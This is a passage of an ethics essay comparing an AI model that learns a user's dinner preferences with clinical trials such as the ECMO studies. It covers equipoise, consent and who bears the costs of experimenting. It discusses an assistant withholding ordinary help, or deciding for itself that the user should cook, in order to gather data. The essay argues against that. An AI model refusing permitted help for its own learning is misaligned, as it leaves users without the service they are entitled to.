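An assistant that thinks the user wants dish A with probability 0.7 rates cooking A above both cooking B and cooking nothing, so it isn't in equipoise. If A and B were equally likely, it would be in equipoise between them, and it could toss a coin and learn from the user's reaction without any expected loss. It would still be sure that cooking either dish was better than cooking nothing.

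Equipoise therefore justifies trying different ways to help much more readily than it justifies not helping. Freedman cites a similar argument in medicine, that placebo trials are ethical only for conditions with no known treatment. Withholding help is easier to justify when helping could do serious harm. If the wrong dish could make the user ill, as in an earlier example, it isn't wrong for an assistant that isn't sure enough of its guess to watch and wait, because the user loses nothing on average by waiting.

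There is also no expert community whose disagreement could justify a trial. The user's partner may be certain that the user wants fish, and their son may be certain that the user wants curry, but nobody needs a trial to settle this when they can ask the user.

The analogy fits better where the assistant doesn't know what the user values. Arthur Schafer proposed that a patient's values could restore equipoise. A doctor may favour the operation with the better survival rate, while the patient cares more about that operation's side effects, which makes the two operations about equally good for that patient. Freedman objected that a competent doctor has already considered what kind of life this patient could have after each treatment. A doctor who then offers the worse one is practising bad medicine, even if the patient agrees.

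That objection assumes that the doctor knows the patient's values well enough to judge. An assistant that is still learning what someone wants can't assume this, so Schafer's argument applies more strongly to assistants than to doctors. But it supports letting the user choose between the options. Medicine needs trials because patients can't tell doctors which drug works, but a user can often tell an assistant which dinner they want.

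The question is hard when users don't yet know their own tastes. If someone has tried neither of two dishes, both they and the assistant may be uncertain which is better for them. Serving each in turn is then a fair experiment, and the user still gets dinner every evening.

### What an assistant owes its user

An assistant that could easily make dinner and doesn't seems to have failed at its job. A stranger walking past the kitchen has little duty to cook, but the user has this assistant so that it will help. Someone might object that a good helper considers the whole month. Holding back one evening to learn what the user wants can be better than guessing every evening, so the duty to serve the user well could require the assistant not to make dinner that evening.

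This is a fair objection to an absolute duty, but it holds only if there was no less harmful way to learn, and asking usually does less harm. The duty to aid at least puts the burden of proof on the helper that withholds help. The duty becomes much stricter when the loss is permanent, as it was for the infant who died in Michigan and couldn't benefit from anything the doctors learned.

Another view treats withholding help as a harm only if it leaves people worse off than they were led to expect. A user who cooks alone is no worse off than someone who never had an assistant, unless they bought no food because they expected to come home to a hot meal. On this view, the developer can avoid doing harm by warning users in advance, so that nobody relies on help that won't come.

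Developers could abuse this by promising very little. They could write in the terms of service that the assistant "may sometimes not assist", which would lower everyone's expectations and so excuse almost anything. The Harvard trial has the same problem. Ware argued that nobody in the control group had been denied ECMO, because the doctors had decided not to use it outside the trial, even for infants close to death. Measured from that baseline, those infants lost nothing, but the people withholding the treatment had also set the baseline, and the parents had no say in it.

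Both American teams used randomised consent, in which doctors assign the treatment first and ask for permission only if it is the new one, so the parents of the control infants weren't told there was a trial. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught families a confusing choice that might leave them feeling guilty. Ware called the policy compassionate but admitted that it conflicted with being open with patients. Royall thought it was a grave mistake. He suggested that if informed parents would have refused, it may have been impossible to do the study ethically.

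A third approach permits experiments when the stakes are low and people give informed consent. Paul Meier, whom Freedman quotes, thought most people would give up "a modest expected gain" to help others learn something valuable. Freedman doubted that enough seriously ill patients would be so generous. One mediocre dinner is a much smaller sacrifice, so Meier's argument seems more convincing for everyday assistants than for the trials he had in mind.

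One of the few advantages of holding back over asking a question is that it doesn't interrupt the user. Asking for consent removes that advantage. An assistant that says "Would you mind cooking tonight so that I can see what you like?" has already interrupted the user, and could just as well have asked what they like. If the user can answer that question, holding back with permission is always worse than asking.

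If the user can't answer reliably, asking permission to hold back is a small drawback. In the earlier case where answers were right 80% of the time, holding back overtook asking the question at 5 evenings. If asking permission annoys the user as much as the question did, that rises to 6 evenings.

Telling people may help the assistant learn. In a clinical trial, informed patients may refuse to join and leave the control group too small. But a user who shares the assistant's goal has a reason to show the assistant more of what they want, and in experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots learned better from a simulated person who was deliberately teaching them. Telling people is less likely to help in a study of how an assistant influences them, because participants who know the purpose may behave differently.

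Restraint can also respect people's choices. Some users like to cook, and an assistant that takes over the kitchen every evening is a nuisance to them, however good the food is. If they have declined help, the assistant isn't withholding it. Freedman distinguished a doctor who accedes to a patient's choice of an inferior treatment from one who offers it. Similarly, an assistant can leave the cooking to a user who wants to do it, but it isn't entitled to decide on its own that cooking tonight would be good for the user's independence, particularly if it would also gain data by holding back. The easiest way to respect the user's choice is to offer help and accept a refusal, from which the assistant also learns something about the user.

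### Early users pay for later ones

When an assistant serves many people in turn, the burden of its learning falls mostly on the first ones. If every dinner in the earlier Lai and Robbins example is for a different person, about 79 of the first 1,000 users have to get the worse dish, but only about 8 of the next 1,000 do. The early users did nothing to deserve worse treatment than those who signed up later.

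The same happened on a small scale in Michigan, where the first infant had a one-in-two chance of conventional care, the second one in three and the tenth one in eleven. Adaptive rules reduce the number of people who get the worse treatment, but those who arrive early still bear more of the risk.

Robertson and colleagues distinguish the individual ethics of treating the patients in a trial well from the collective ethics of learning what will help everyone else. The two can conflict over how large a trial should be. With five treatments and equal groups, four in five patients don't get the best treatment, so a shorter trial exposes fewer people to worse ones. An adaptive trial gives more of its patients the better treatment but may need more patients to reach a reliable answer. Robertson and colleagues also note that Thompson sampling became very popular in machine learning while adaptive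 trials remained rare in medicine, partly because of the first ECMO trial. Software developers adopted the method without a comparable public argument about who should bear its burdens.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues discussed systems that experiment on people autonomously, without a researcher who plans each test. They considered the ethical questions urgent because such systems were reaching services on which large populations depend, including transport. On their project's Microsoft page, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, the group complained that there was very little public debate about how these experiments affect individuals and communities. People who depend on a bus service can't opt out as easily as they could drop an app that serves odd dinners, and they may not know that the service is testing anything on them.

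A developer can share the burden more fairly by asking for volunteers or charging early users less, although volunteers may have unusual tastes. It can also avoid some deliberate exploration, because Bastani and colleagues showed that a greedy rule often learns enough when its users are sufficiently varied.

Royall suggested another source of evidence that requires no withholding. Hospitals could have studied infants who did not get ECMO because the machines were busy or the staff weren't available. There were five such cases during the Harvard trial. Similarly, people sometimes cook without their assistant because it is offline or they are on holiday. If they are willing to share what they made, the assistant can learn how they cook without help. This evidence may be biased, since holiday cooking differs from ordinary weeknight cooking.

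### Do people object to being part of an experiment?

People may dislike even a fair experiment. In 2019 Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported on 16 studies with 5,873 participants. As Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* explains, each participant read about a leader with a goal. In one version the leader adopted policy A for everyone, in another policy B, and in a third ran a randomised test of both before choosing. Participants then rated how appropriate the decision was.

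People often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a test comparing the two. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes the researchers' summary that this happened even when there was no reason to prefer A to B. Unequal treatment can't fully explain the effect either, because it persisted when every version of the story treated people unequally and at random.

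Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, challenged Meyer's statistics. In their own research, people disliked a company's experiment no more than the worse of its two conditions. They also corrected the analysis of Meyer's data for 7 of the 9 scenarios, and the aversion to experiments disappeared in all 7.

Average ratings could suggest an aversion to experiments even if nobody objects to experiments as such. Suppose half of all people rate policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half do the opposite. Each policy then averages 3. If everyone rates a test comparing the two policies as low as the policy they like less, the test averages 1. A study can't easily detect this if each person rates only policy A, only policy B or only the test.

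In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) therefore had the same people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. In five preregistered studies, they again found people who objected to the experiment while approving of both policies. This is good evidence that the aversion to experiments exists, though some objections surely come from disliking one of the policies.

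People would probably object to an experiment that gives help to one group and withholds it from another. Those who judge an experiment by its worse condition would object as much as they would to withdrawing the assistant from everyone. Those who dislike experiments as such would have a further reason to object. That dislike doesn't prove that the experiment is wrong, since people may also object to trials that would save lives, but a developer that ignores it is likely to lose their trust.

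In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, Meyer suggested that hospitals tell patients openly that nobody knows whether A or B is better and ask whether they would help to find out. An assistant can ask each user the same question, and anyone who declines can still get the help they asked for.
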